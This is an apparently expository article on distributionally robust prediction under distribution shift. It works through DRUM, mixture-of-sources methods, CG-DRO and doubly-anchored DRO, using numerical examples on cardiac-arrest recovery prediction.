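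The hardest problem is choosing Γ. A causal analyst can increase Γ until the conclusion fails, then let readers decide whether a confounder that strong is believable. Cornfield, for example, never had to say how strong the real gene was. But a hospital that wants to deploy a predictor has to choose one value of Γ, or one function Γ(x), and use the predictions it produces. Sahoo and colleagues call this a key limitation of their work, since the source data can't identify Γ.

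## Bounding the average shift, and what the worst case then predicts

An analyst who can't defend a limit on the shift for every kind of patient may still be able to defend a limit on the average shift across patients. DRUM, Li and colleagues' method for missing covariates, uses an average limit, but its adversary can change only the distribution of A given X, whereas RU regression lets the adversary change outcomes directly. Even with no limit, DRUM's adversary can't push a recovery rate outside the range that A allows, while an adversary with no limit on changes to Y given X could push it to zero.

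DRUM's predictor solves

$$\max_{m}\;\min_{Q_{A\mid X}\in\,\mathcal C(\delta)}\;E\big[Y^2-(Y-m(X))^2\big],\qquad \mathcal C(\delta)=\Big\{Q_{A\mid X}:\;E_{X\sim P_X}\big[\mathcal E(Q_{A\mid X},P_{A\mid X})\big]\le\delta\Big\}.$$

In the first expectation, X comes from the target, A from the adversary's distribution, and Y from the source's distribution of Y given X and A. The quantity in brackets is the gain over the null predictor, which is the reduction in squared error relative to always predicting zero. The budget δ limits the average, over the source's patients, of the energy distance ℰ between the adversary's distribution of A and the source's.

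This objective also makes sense when A is observed. Li and colleagues suggest it for cases where a model must not use an input such as race, or where a covariate is available but too unstable to rely on.

### Energy distance

Gábor Székely introduced energy distance in lectures in the mid-1980s and modelled it on Newton's potential energy, according to *From Kinetic Theory to AI* (2025). Let A and A′ be independent draws from P, and Ã and Ã′ independent draws from Q. Then

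$$\mathcal E(P,Q)=2\,E\|A-\tilde A\|-E\|A-A'\|-E\|\tilde A-\tilde A'\|.$$

The first term measures how far apart two patients from different populations typically are, and the other two subtract the typical distance between patients from the same population. If P and Q are identical, everything cancels. Rizzo and Székely (2016), in *Energy distance*, state the converse as well: the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. (Some authors take the square root of this expression. Li and colleagues don't, and neither do the calculations below.)

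Limiting only how far the mean of A can move would be enough if f̄(x, a), the expected outcome given X and A, were linear in a, because the average outcome would then depend on A only through its mean. Suppose instead that 5% of patients recover at a blood pH of 7.0, 10% at 7.2 and 35% at 7.4. If every patient in the source has a pH of 7.2, the recovery rate is 10%. If half the target's patients have a pH of 7.0 and half 7.4, the mean is still 7.2 but the recovery rate is 20%. This shift would use up none of a budget on the mean, but the energy distance between the source and target distributions of pH is 2 × 0.2 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.2.

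If the definition squared the distances, the same calculation would give 2 × 0.04 − 0 − 0.08 = 0. *From Kinetic Theory to AI* confirms that with an exponent of 2 the formula compares only the means.

Unlike a KL budget, an energy-distance budget lets the adversary add kinds of patients that the source lacks, such as those with a pH of 7.0 or 7.4 in this example. That is realistic if care differs a lot between countries, but the source data contain no outcomes for such patients, so f̄ is an extrapolation for them.

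δ also depends on the units of measurement. *Estimating Feature-Label Dependence Using Gini Distance Statistics* (2019) includes the rule that multiplying a variable by a constant multiplies the energy distance by the constant's absolute value. Recording response time in seconds instead of minutes would therefore make the energy distance for the same shift 60 times as large. Li and colleagues avoid this by standardising the continuous covariates with the source's statistics. On that scale, moving a single normally distributed covariate by half a standard deviation gives an energy distance of about 0.14, and moving it by a full standard deviation gives about 0.54.

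### Solving for the worst case

The objective contains a maximum over all predictors and a minimum over all distributions of A given X, but Li and colleagues reduce it to one minimisation. Start by expanding the square:

$$Y^2-(Y-m)^2=2Ym-m^2 .$$

Averaging over Y replaces it with f̄(x, a), which is the same in both populations by conditional stability. Averaging over A then replaces f̄(x, a) with μ_Q(x) = E_Q[Y | X = x], the mean outcome when A follows Q, so the gain at x is 2μ_Q(x)m(x) − m(x)². Because the Y² terms have cancelled, the gain depends on the outcome's mean but not its variance.

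In the original problem, the analyst commits to a predictor and the adversary responds. The problem is much easier in the opposite order, with the analyst responding to a known distribution. The analyst does at least as well moving second, so swapping the order might raise the value of the game. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, gave conditions under which the value stays the same, extending John von Neumann's result for finite games. The objective must be concave in the analyst's choice, convex in the adversary's, and satisfy mild continuity conditions. Both must choose from convex sets, at least one of which is compact.

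The gain is concave in m because of the −m² term, and it is linear in Q because μ_Q is an average over Q. Any function of x may serve as a predictor, so the analyst's set is convex. The adversary's set is also convex. *The energy distance for ensemble and scenario reduction* (2020) describes energy distance as a weighted squared distance between characteristic functions, E[e^{itA}]. Mixing two distributions mixes their characteristic functions in the same proportions, and a squared distance is convex, so any mixture of two distributions within the budget is also within the budget.

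With the order reversed, the analyst faces a fixed Q and maximises 2μ_Q(x)m(x) − m(x)² separately at each x. The derivative, 2μ_Q(x) − 2m(x), is zero at m(x) = μ_Q(x), where the gain is μ_Q(x)². The adversary is left with

$$\min_{Q_{A\mid X}\in\,\mathcal C(\delta)}\;E_{X\sim Q_X}\big[\mu_Q(X)^2\big],$$

and the robust predictor m\* is the conditional mean under the distribution that attains this minimum. In other words, DRUM looks for the plausible distribution of A that makes the predictions as small as possible in mean square, then predicts as if that distribution were true. DRUM carries out the search with a neural network.

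Li and colleagues check convexity but not compactness. A geometric argument avoids the need for it. The functions μ_Q that the adversary can produce form a convex set, and m\* is the member closest to the zero function. Moving from m\* towards any other member μ can't at first reduce the distance to zero, which means that E[m\*(μ − m\*)] ≥ 0. The gain of m\* against μ is therefore

$$2E[\mu\, m^*]-E[m^{*2}]\;\ge\;E[m^{*2}] .$$

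No predictor can guarantee more, because E[m\*²] is the largest gain available when the target's conditional mean is m\* itself. (If no distribution in the set attains the minimum, the same argument works for the limiting function, provided f̄ is bounded.)

The argument fails if the set isn't convex. Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common, and an adversary must set their recovery rates to either 10% and 50% or 50% and 10%. An analyst who knows which pair is true can achieve a gain of 0.13. An analyst who doesn't know does best by predicting 30% for everyone, which gives 0.09. If mixtures of the two pairs are allowed, the adversary can also choose 30% for everyone, and the worst-case gain is then 0.09 whether or not the analyst knows the adversary's choice.

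### An example with one binary covariate

Consider a single kind of patient, so that X plays no role, with a recovery rate of 0.1 when A = 0 and 0.5 when A = 1. In the source, 30% of patients have A = 1, so ordinary training predicts 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. (DRUM's network assumes a continuous A, so the example illustrates the objective rather than the algorithm.)

Let p be the share of patients with A = 1 in the source and q the share in the target. The distance between two patients is 1 if their values of A differ and 0 otherwise, so

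$$\mathcal E = 2\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]-2p(1-p)-2q(1-q)=2(p-q)^2 .$$

A budget of δ therefore lets q move by up to √(δ/2) in either direction. The recovery rate is 0.1 + 0.4q, and its square is smallest when q is as low as possible. With δ = 0.02 the adversary lowers q from 0.3 to 0.2, and the robust prediction is 0.18. With δ = 0.08 it lowers q to 0.1, and the prediction is 0.14. Doubling the shift takes four times the budget. At δ = 0.18 no patients with A = 1 remain, and the prediction stays at 0.10 for any larger budget.

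Now suppose the target has shifted the other way, and half its patients have A = 1. The right answer is 0.30. The robust prediction of 0.14 is off by 0.16, twice the error of ordinary training, even though a budget of 0.08 is just large enough to include this target. The gains of the two predictions under three possible targets are:

| Target's P(A = 1) | Right answer | Gain from predicting 0.22 | Gain from predicting 0.14 |
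|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.0132 | 0.0196 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.0484 | 0.0420 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.0836 | 0.0644 |

The guarantee holds, since the robust prediction's gain never falls below 0.0196. But it applies only to the smallest gain, which occurs where recovery is rarest. The robust prediction beats the ordinary one only if fewer than 20% of the target's patients have A = 1, so including the true target in the uncertainty set doesn't ensure that the robust prediction is the better choice.

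### The reference value

The adversary lowers the recovery rate because the gain is measured against a prediction of zero. If another analyst codes death or severe disability as 1 and good recovery as 0, the expected outcome becomes 0.9 when A = 0 and 0.5 when A = 1, and ordinary training predicts 0.78. The adversary now lowers the prediction by increasing the share of patients with A = 1. With δ = 0.02 it raises q to 0.4 and the prediction falls to 0.74, which is a 26% chance of recovery. With δ = 0.08 the chance of recovery is 30%. So two analysts with the same data and the same δ = 0.08 would tell a patient that the chance of recovery is 14% or 30%, depending on which outcome they coded as 1.

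Ordinary squared error doesn't have this problem, because swapping the labels only changes the sign of Y − m. But the null predictor depends on the coding, since predicting zero means that nobody recovers under the first coding and that everybody does under the second.

Li and colleagues deliberately use zero as the reference, to measure how useful a predictor is compared with making no prediction. The worst-case objective then favours predictors whose improvement persists under adverse distributions of A. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) use the same gain in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* and justify it better. If the outcome has mean zero, the gain is the variance that the predictor explains. In their example, the outcome is the sum of two effects, one identical in every source population and the other scattered around zero. The robust predictor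 keeps the shared effect and drops the other. Zero is a natural reference there because it means no effect.

That argument doesn't carry over well to probabilities, because telling a family that the chance of recovery is zero is making a very strong prediction, not declining to make one. Subtracting the source's mean from the outcome doesn't help either. In the binary example, it moves the reference to 0.22, and the prediction then stays at 0.22 whatever the adversary's budget.

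Wang, Bühlmann and Guo also derive the result for an arbitrary reference function h(x). The gain becomes (Y − h(X))² − (Y − m(X))², and the robust predictor is the member of the set closest to h instead of the one closest to zero. Relabelling the outcome is the same as replacing h = 0 with h = 1. If h is in the set, the robust predictor is h, and increasing the budget does not change it. In the binary example with h = 0.15, the prediction is 0.18 at δ = 0.02, and 0.15 at δ = 0.08 and every larger budget.

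The choice of reference affects which target counts as the worst, but not which of two predictors is better for any single target, because the reference term is the same for both predictors. The reference is a guess about where the target lies, and an analyst should defend it as one. Xiong, Guo and Cai, whose work Wang, Bühlmann and Guo cite, take it from a regression fitted to a few labelled target observations. A hospital that knows only its overall recovery rate could use that rate as its reference.

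In the cardiac-arrest study, Y = 1 means a good recovery, so the worst case lowers the predicted chance of recovery. This coding amounts to a guess that recovery is rarer in the target population, and the guess was good, since recovery was much rarer in Singapore, Japan and Korea than in the United States. If poor outcomes had been coded as 1, the same worst-case step would have raised the predicted recovery rates, moving them away from the Asian ones. Neither the US data nor Singapore's covariates determine which coding to use. A clinician might well have expected worse outcomes in Singapore, but that expectation is additional information that δ doesn't capture.

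### Squared error and regret

Plain squared error removes the reference altogether. At a given x, the expected squared error of a prediction m is

$$E_Q\big[(Y-m)^2\mid x\big]=\mathrm{Var}_Q(Y\mid x)+\big(\mu_Q(x)-m\big)^2 .$$

After the same exchange of maximum and minimum, the analyst sets m = μ_Q, and the adversary chooses the distribution with the largest average variance. For an outcome of 0 or 1, the variance is μ(1 − μ), which is largest at μ = 0.5. In the binary example, the prediction therefore rises to 0.26 at δ = 0.02 and 0.30 at δ = 0.08, moving towards 0.5 as it does in RU regression.

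With other outcomes, the adversary can increase the error through noise that no predictor could remove. Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients will stay. Patients with A = 0 stay 4 days on average with a standard deviation of 1, and those with A = 1 stay 6 days with a standard deviation of 5. The squared-error adversary uses its whole budget to add patients with A = 1, because their stays vary so much, and the prediction moves towards 6 days. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo find the same effect when the adversary mixes two source populations. If one is far noisier than the other, the robust model is the noisy population's model. A hospital that needs a bound on the error itself, rather than on the improvement over some reference, still has to accept this behaviour.

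A third option is regret, the difference between a predictor's squared error and the lowest error possible in that target. Noise cancels here too, leaving (μ_Q(x) − m(x))², and there is no reference to choose. The best predictor is the centre of the smallest ball that contains every conditional mean the adversary can produce. In the binary example that is the middle of an interval:

| δ | Possible recovery rates | Gain, recovery coded 1 | Gain, recovery coded 0 | Squared error | Regret |
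|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.02 | 0.18–0.26 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 0.08 | 0.14–0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.18 | 0.10–0.34 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 0.32 | 0.10–0.38 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

All the entries are chances of recovery. Minimising regret leaves the ordinary prediction unchanged until the lower end of the interval reaches its floor of 0.10. After that, only the upper end can move.

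Wang, Bühlmann and Guo prove a similar result for mixtures of several sources. When the set is a small enough region around a prior guess, the regret solution is that guess, and shrinking the region further doesn't change it. They consider this a drawback of regret, because the solution should depend on the amount of uncertainty. They also show that computing the solution is NP-hard for general convex sets, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

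The computational objection is serious, but the other one seems weaker. If an analyst has no idea whether the target has more or fewer patients with A = 1, staying at 0.22 is reasonable. The gain moves the prediction only because its reference lies on one side of the interval. That move is arbitrary unless there is a good reason for the reference, in which case it is useful.

### How the adversary spends an average budget

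A limit on the average shift differs from a limit at every x only when there are several kinds of patient. Suppose A affects outcomes for only a quarter of patients, with the recovery rates used above, and the source and target have the same mix of patients. A limit of 0.02 at every x gives this quarter a prediction of 0.18. If 0.02 limits only the average, the adversary can shift only this quarter, by 0.08, which lowers their prediction to 0.14. In general, an average limit of δ allows a shift of up to δ/w in a group that makes up a share w of the source.

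When A affects everyone, the adversary divides the budget. For a binary A, let s(x) be the reduction in the share of patients with A = 1, and let b(x) = f̄(x, 1) − f̄(x, 0) be the effect of A on the outcome. Attaching a multiplier λ to the budget and setting the derivative at each x to zero gives

$$s(x)=\frac{\rho(x)\,b(x)\,m^*(x)}{2\lambda},$$

where ρ(x) is the density ratio q(x)/p(x), as long as the shift doesn't exhaust the patients with A = 1. The adversary shifts A most where it has a large effect and where the prediction is already high. (With a reference of h, the last factor becomes m\*(x) − h(x), so the coding of the outcome also decides who gets the most protection.)

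The density ratio appears because Li and colleagues average the budget over the source's patients but the gain over the target's. Shifting the distribution of A for a kind of patient that is rare in the source and common in the target therefore uses little of the budget and has a large effect on the objective. At covariate values that occur only in the target, shifts use none of the budget, so the adversary can choose any distribution of A.

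As a result, the prediction for one patient depends on who else is in the target. Take the real shares of shockable rhythms from the registries and combine them with invented recovery rates: 10% or 50% for shockable patients, depending on A, and 5% or 25% for the others. Let 30% of both groups have A = 1 in the source, so that ordinary training predicts 22% and 11%. With δ = 0.02, the robust predictions are:

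| Budget and target | Shockable share of target | Prediction, shockable | Prediction, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average budget, US mix | 43.4% | 16.3% | 10.1% |
| Average budget, Singapore | 17.4% | 17.8% | 9.1% |
| Average budget, Japan | 7.0% | 19.8% | 8.5% |
| Budget at every x, any target | any | 18.0% | 9.0% |

With the same training data and budget, a shockable patient would get a prediction of 16.3% in a population like that of the United States and 19.8% in one like Japan's. Shockable patients are so rare in Japan that lowering their recovery rate barely reduces the average gain, so the adversary uses most of its budget on other patients. A hospital that uses an average budget should therefore solve the problem again for each new target population instead of reusing a robust model from another country. With a limit at every x, by contrast, each prediction depends only on the patient's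 own covariates.

The protection is also uneven across patients. With the US mix, the adversary concentrates the shift on shockable patients, and the prediction for the others falls only from 11% to 10.1%. But the same set includes a target in which the whole allowed shift falls on those other patients and lowers their recovery rate to 8.3%. The guarantee still holds for that target, but only for the population's average gain.

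An average budget has an advantage when the shift is concentrated. If outcomes depend on A for every patient, but a quarter of patients have shifted by 0.08 and the rest have not shifted, an average budget of 0.02 covers the target. An analyst who sets the same limit at every x, without knowing which quarter has shifted, would need a limit of 0.08.

Average budgets are also easier to work with. A registry contains one value of A for each patient, and few patients share exactly the same age, sex, rhythm and history, so the source data contain little direct evidence about the distribution of A at a single x. Averages over all patients are much easier to estimate, and the optimisation needs a single multiplier λ instead of one for every x.

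## Using several sources or target covariates to narrow the set

A divergence budget limits the size of a shift but barely restricts its direction. Labelled data from several populations can narrow the set, because they show how conditional distributions differ in practice. The analyst can then restrict the adversary to the kinds of differences seen among those populations, instead of allowing every distribution within a certain distance. The target's covariates can narrow the set further.

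### Mixtures of source populations

Suppose there are L labelled sources P₁, …, P_L. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo assume that the target's conditional distribution is a mixture of theirs:

$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\pi_l\,p_l(y\mid x),\qquad \pi_l\ge 0,\quad \sum_l\pi_l=1 .$$

The weights π are unknown but the same at every x. The uncertainty set contains every such mixture, combined with the target's own covariate distribution. The analyst doesn't need to choose a δ, because the differences between the sources determine the size of the set.

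The objective is the gain over the null predictor, as in DRUM, so the robust predictor is again the conditional mean in the set with the smallest mean square. Write μ_l(x) for the mean outcome at x in source l. Every conditional mean in the set has the form Σ π_l μ_l(x), and its mean square over the target's covariates is

$$E_{Q_X}\Big[\Big(\sum_l \pi_l\,\mu_l(X)\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_{k,l}\pi_k\pi_l\,\Gamma_{kl},\qquad \Gamma_{kl}=E_{Q_X}[\mu_k(X)\mu_l(X)] .$$

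The search over distributions has become a quadratic problem in L numbers, which standard software solves at once. The robust predictor is m\*(x) = Σ π\*_l μ_l(x), a weighted average of the source models. Only the means enter this calculation, so it is enough for the target's conditional mean to be a mixture of the sources' means. With two sources, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi_1^*=\frac{\Gamma_{22}-\Gamma_{12}}{\Gamma_{11}+\Gamma_{22}-2\Gamma_{12}},$$

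replaced by 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

In an invented example, 40% of shockable patients and 5% of the others recover in registry A, compared with 20% and 15% in registry B. If a fifth of the target's patients are shockable, then Γ_AA = 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.034, and similarly Γ_BB = 0.026 and Γ_AB = 0.022. The weight on A is 0.004/0.016 = 0.25, which gives predictions of 25% for shockable patients and 12.5% for the others. The gain is 0.025 whether the target's outcomes follow A, B or any mixture of the two. The gain could be as low as 0.010 with A's model alone, 0.018 with B's alone and 0.022 with their plain average.

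The robust predictor depends on the target's covariates. With the US share of shockable patients, 43.4%, the formula gives A a negative weight, so the robust predictor is B's model.

It also depends on the zero reference. If the analyst adds a third registry where only 5% of one kind of patient and 2% of the other recover, that registry gets all the weight, because its model is the closest to zero for both kinds. Adding a source never shrinks the set of mixtures, so it cannot raise the guaranteed gain.

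Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced this idea in 2015 as maximin effects, for large datasets in which different groups follow different linear regressions. Suppose there is a single covariate with mean zero, and each group has its own slope. The maximin effect is the weighted average of the slopes that is closest to zero, with weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. Slopes of 3 and 1 give a maximin effect of 1, and slopes of 3 and −1 give 0, so the covariate keeps an effect only if its slope has the same sign in every group. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo extended this from linear regressions to any model that predicts a mean.

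### Estimating the weights

Each source fits its own model by whatever method suits it, and the analyst estimates Γ by averaging products of the fitted predictions over the target's covariates. Errors in the models carry straight over into Γ. To first order, the error in Γ_kl is

$$E_{Q_X}\big[\hat\mu_k(\hat\mu_l-\mu_l)\big]+E_{Q_X}\big[\hat\mu_l(\hat\mu_k-\mu_k)\big].$$

The outcomes in source l make it possible to estimate the first of these terms. The analyst computes the residuals of the model on data not used to fit it and weights them by ρ_l(x), the density ratio between the target's covariates and that source's:

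$$\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i}\rho_l(X_i)\,\hat\mu_k(X_i)\big(\hat\mu_l(X_i)-Y_i\big).$$

The data in source k give the second term in the same way. Subtracting both terms leaves a product of two of the models' errors, plus a term from the estimated density ratios. In simulations with three sources of 100 to 1,000 observations each, the correction brought the weights and the final predictor closer to their ideal values than the uncorrected estimate did.

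Hospitals can run this procedure without exchanging labelled patient records, since the central step needs only fitted models and averages. But estimating the density ratios requires sending each source information about the target's covariates.

An analyst who knows something about the target can also restrict the weights to a region around a prior guess. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo tested this in a simulation with four sources whose true weights were 60% for one and about 13% for each of the others. The restricted method beat the unrestricted one even when the guess was fitted to only 20 labelled target observations. But restricting the weights to a tight region around equal weights, which was the wrong guess here, did worse than not restricting them.

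They also predicted fine-particle pollution in Beijing from the weather, with five monitoring stations as sources and seven as targets. They scored each method by its gain at the worst target station in each of 16 seasons. The mixture method came first in every season except the winter of 2015, when it was slightly behind group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). Group DRO minimises the worst average loss across the sources and ignores the target's covariates. These conditions favour the assumption, because all twelve stations are in one city and share much of their weather and pollution.

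### Targets outside the mixture

A population made by pooling patients from A and B in equal numbers sounds like an obvious member of the set. It usually isn't one. Suppose that 10% of A's patients and 30% of B's are shockable, so that the pooled share is 20%, as in the example. Three-quarters of the pooled shockable patients then come from B, but only 44% of the others do. The mixture weights differ between the two kinds of patient, whereas the set requires them to be equal. The robust predictor of 25% and 12.5%, with its promised gain of 0.025, does as follows:

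| Target with 20% shockable patients | Recovery, shockable | Recovery, other | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes as in A | 40% | 5% | 0.025 |
| Outcomes as in B | 20% | 15% | 0.025 |
| Equal numbers of patients from A and B | 25% | 9.4% | 0.019 |
| Recovery rarer than in either | 10% | 3% | −0.009 |

The robust predictor falls short of the guarantee on the pooled population, even though every patient in it came from one of the sources. In the last row, it does worse than predicting a zero chance of recovery for every patient. The analyst could not detect either failure from the target's covariates, because all four targets have the same covariates.

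The pooled target would belong to Group DRO's uncertainty set, which mixes the joint distributions of X and Y. But that set contains few covariate distributions other than those of the sources and their mixtures, so it will usually exclude a target whose covariates are distributed differently. For a new hospital, it seems better to fix the observed covariates and mix only the conditional distributions of Y given X, provided the analyst treats the mixture as an approximation.

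### Classification with cross-entropy

Squared error gives a neat solution, but most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, which penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, keep the same set of mixtures and change the loss. They call the method CG-DRO. For an outcome of 0 or 1 and a logistic model with coefficients θ, the problem is

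$$\min_\theta\max_{\pi}\;E_{Q_X}\big[\log(1+e^{\theta^\top X})\big]-\sum_l\pi_l\,\theta^\top\nu_l,\qquad \nu_l=E_{Q_X}\big[X\,\mu_l(X)\big].$$

The outcomes in each source matter only through the vector ν_l. The first term depends only on the target's covariates, so a large unlabelled sample is enough to estimate it well.

Cross-entropy has no reference prediction, so the adversary chooses the mixture that is hardest to predict. In the two-registry example, it puts all its weight on B, where recovery is more common overall and therefore harder to predict. The predictions become 20% and 15%, instead of the 25% and 12.5% that the gain produced with the same sources and target.

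The weights have no closed-form solution here, so Guo and colleagues compute them with Mirror Prox, which updates θ and π together. Each round, it takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the trial point, and uses them to take the actual step from where the round began. This keeps θ and π from circling around the solution. The researchers correct the estimate of ν_l so that errors in the fitted source models and density ratios affect it only at higher order. In a simulation with two sources, they varied the first source's share of the data from 10% to 90%, and CG-DRO had a lower worst-case loss than Group DRO and ordinary training throughout.

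A researcher may want to test whether a covariate has any effect in the robust model, since an effect that remains under the worst mixture is probably stable. The usual confidence intervals rely on the estimate being normally distributed around the true value, but this can fail in two situations. If one source dominates, the true weight on another may be zero, and its estimate can err above zero but never below it, so the errors are skewed. If two sources have nearly the same conditional distribution, the data barely determine how to divide the weight between them, and small changes in the sample can change the estimated weights a lot. The ordinary bootstrap fails in such cases too. Guo and colleagues construct intervals from random perturbations of the estimated problem, and prove that these intervals keep their stated coverage while shrinking at the usual rate as the data grow.

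### Letting the covariates move as well

All these methods treat the target's covariate distribution as known, but ten unlabelled images per class are too few to determine it. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) therefore let the adversary change the covariate distribution as well as the conditional distribution. The adversary may choose any mixture weights within a distance ε₂ of equal weights and move each target image by up to ε₁ in a neural network's learned feature space.

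Training repeats three steps. The first moves the features of each target image in the direction that raises the loss. The second raises the weights of the source classifiers whose labels the current model predicts worst. The third updates the model to reduce the loss, using the weighted average of the source classifiers' probabilities as the label for each image.

Although the method is designed for several sources, every experiment had only one. The researchers drew ten random subsamples from it, each a fifth of its size, and treated them as separate sources. The results below are percentages of target images classified correctly. The digit tasks used ten unlabelled target images per class. The "best rival" is the most accurate competing method that did not train on target labels.

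| Source → target | Source data only | Best rival | Robust, tuned on target labels | Robust, tuned without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 59.6 | 66.8 | 91.3 | 85.1 |
| Handwritten → postal digits | 63.4 | 85.4 | 91.2 | 90.5 |
| Postal → handwritten digits | 60.4 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 87.6 |
| Waterbirds photographed on land | 48.4 | 61.4 | 87.3 | 83.3 |
| Blond men | 35.5 | 63.0 | 85.0 | 76.0 |
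| Green zeros | 0.9 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 4.9 |

The last column is the fairest guide to performance on a target without outcomes. The method still leads there, even though its rivals had a small labelled target sample for tuning. Its lead on the digit tasks is smaller with 100 images per class, at 92.9% against 83.3% in the first row and 96.6% against 96.1% in the third.

It is less clear that the mixture improved accuracy. Random subsamples of one source all have the same conditional distribution, so the ten classifiers differ only through sampling noise, and with enough data the set of mixtures would shrink to a point. The paper's sensitivity check supports this doubt. With ten images per class on the postal-to-handwritten task, accuracy changed sharply with ε₁ and hardly at all with ε₂.

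The last three tasks need more caution because each target contains only one class, such as waterbirds on land. A model that answered "waterbird" to every photograph would score 100% on that target. The figures measure how well a model overcomes a misleading association between birds and backgrounds, but not how much accuracy it loses on other data.

The robust method does poorly on the green zeros because this target lies outside the set. The source contains red zeros, red ones and green ones, so every green digit in it is a one. A mixture of classifiers trained on its subsamples is therefore unlikely to label a green digit zero, and the robust method gets at most 7.5% right. Group DRO reached 73.1% when the researchers gave it labelled examples from the target.

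### Two anchors instead of one

An analyst with one real source and the target's covariates can combine them in another way. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from two reference distributions. One is the source P. The other, P°, pairs the target's covariates with the source's conditional, so P°(x, y) = q(x)p(y | x). Their uncertainty set contains the distributions close to both:

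$$\mathcal U=\big\{Q' : D(Q'\,\|\,P)\le\delta_S \;\text{ and }\; D(Q'\,\|\,P^\circ)\le\delta_T\big\}.$$

With KL divergence, the two distances are closely related:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q'\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q'\,\|\,P^\circ)+E_{Q'}[\log\rho(X)],$$

where ρ is the density ratio. If Q′ has the target's own covariates, the last term is just the covariate shift, which is 0.153 for heart rhythm between the United States and Singapore. Both limits then apply to the same quantity, the average conditional shift, and the effective budget is the smaller of δ_T and δ_S − 0.153. The source anchor does separate work only when the adversary also moves the covariates, which this set allows. That freedom seems unnecessary if the hospital has thousands of covariate records, but is sensible if the records are few or unreliable. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar propose a version for noisy target covariates, with KL divergence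 around the source and squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of densities, around P°.

When both limits use KL divergence, the worst case weights each source observation in proportion to

$$\rho(x)^{\alpha}\,e^{\ell/\nu}.$$

The exponential factor gives more weight to large losses ℓ, and ν controls how much more. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how strongly each limit binds. Without the exponential factor, the weights are a long-established compromise between ignoring covariate shift (α = 0) and correcting it fully (α = 1). For heart rhythm, α = 0.5 changes the weights from 0.40 and 1.46 to 0.63 and 1.21, which brings the shockable share to 28.7%, between the US and Singapore figures. The milder weights preserve more of the effective sample size but match the target less closely.

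Kepplinger and Vidyashankar's bounds do not assume that the conditional distribution carries over. Let κ = KL(Q ‖ P°), which is the average conditional shift of the real target Q, and let the loss lie between 0 and M. If Q is in the set, the worst-case risk Ψ of any predictor satisfies

$$R_Q\;\le\;\Psi\;\le\;R_Q+M\Big(\sqrt{\delta_T/2}+\sqrt{\kappa/2}\Big),$$

where R_Q is its real risk in the target. The first inequality is the guarantee, and the second limits how pessimistic Ψ can be.

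For the hypothetical patients whose recovery rate falls from 20% to 7.5%, κ is 0.061. A prediction of 20% has a squared error of 0.085 in that target. With δ_T = 0.061 and no covariate shift, the worst case is a recovery rate of 35%, so Ψ is 0.25. The upper bound on Ψ is 0.43. Predicting 50% for everybody has a squared error of exactly 0.25 in any population, so a ceiling of 0.25 is correct but not very useful.

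A second bound covers predictors trained with the weights ρ(x)^α alone. The gap between the weighted source risk and the target risk is at most

$$M\Big(\sqrt{d_\alpha/2}+\sqrt{\kappa/2}\Big),$$

where d_α is the KL divergence of the reweighted covariates from the target's. An analyst can estimate d_α, and at α = 1 it is zero. The term in κ, here 0.175, stays the same whatever the weights and however much source data there is. Similarly, Kepplinger and Vidyashankar prove that a weighted local average estimates the source's regression function consistently, but this result carries over to the target only if the two regression functions are equal.

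The guarantee does not hold if the target is outside either limit. With δ_T = 0.02, the ceiling for the same prediction would be 0.21, and a target with a recovery rate of 35% would exceed it. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar state explicitly that the observed target data cannot confirm that the target is within both limits.

### When the data do not determine the worst case

So far the analyst has been able to write down the uncertainty set, at least in principle. Another approach defines the set through a causal model and learns the model from several sources, in which case the data may leave the set itself uncertain. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this for a linear model,

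$$Y=\beta^{*\top}X+\xi .$$

Each population has its own additive shift in the covariates, while β\* and the noise distribution stay the same. A hidden cause may affect both X and ξ, so a shift in X can also change the distribution of Y given X.

The sources identify β\* only in the directions in which they differ. Comparing two registries with different ambulance response times shows the effect of response time, but it can't show the causal effect of drug dose if patients in both get the same doses. Outcomes in a target with different doses could then be almost anything.

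Suppose the target's average for one such covariate moves by a. If the predictor gives this covariate the coefficient β and its true coefficient is β\*, the shift adds a²(β\* − β)² to the squared error. The data are compatible with many values of β\*, so Kostin and colleagues take the worst of those too. If the only restriction is |β\*| ≤ C, the largest possible addition is

$$a^2\,(C+|\beta|)^2 .$$

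With a = 2 and C = 1, the worst-case extra error is 9 for a coefficient of 0.5 and 4 for a coefficient of zero. For large shifts in a new direction, the best predictor therefore ignores the covariate in that direction, however well that covariate predicts in the sources. For small shifts, it still makes some use of the covariate. Even the best predictor's worst-case error grows in proportion to a².

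Existing methods can do much worse than this limit. Anchor regression protects against stronger versions of the shifts already present in the training data, and is optimal when the target shifts only in those directions. If large shifts in new directions are also possible, its worst-case error grows faster than necessary, much like that of ordinary least squares.

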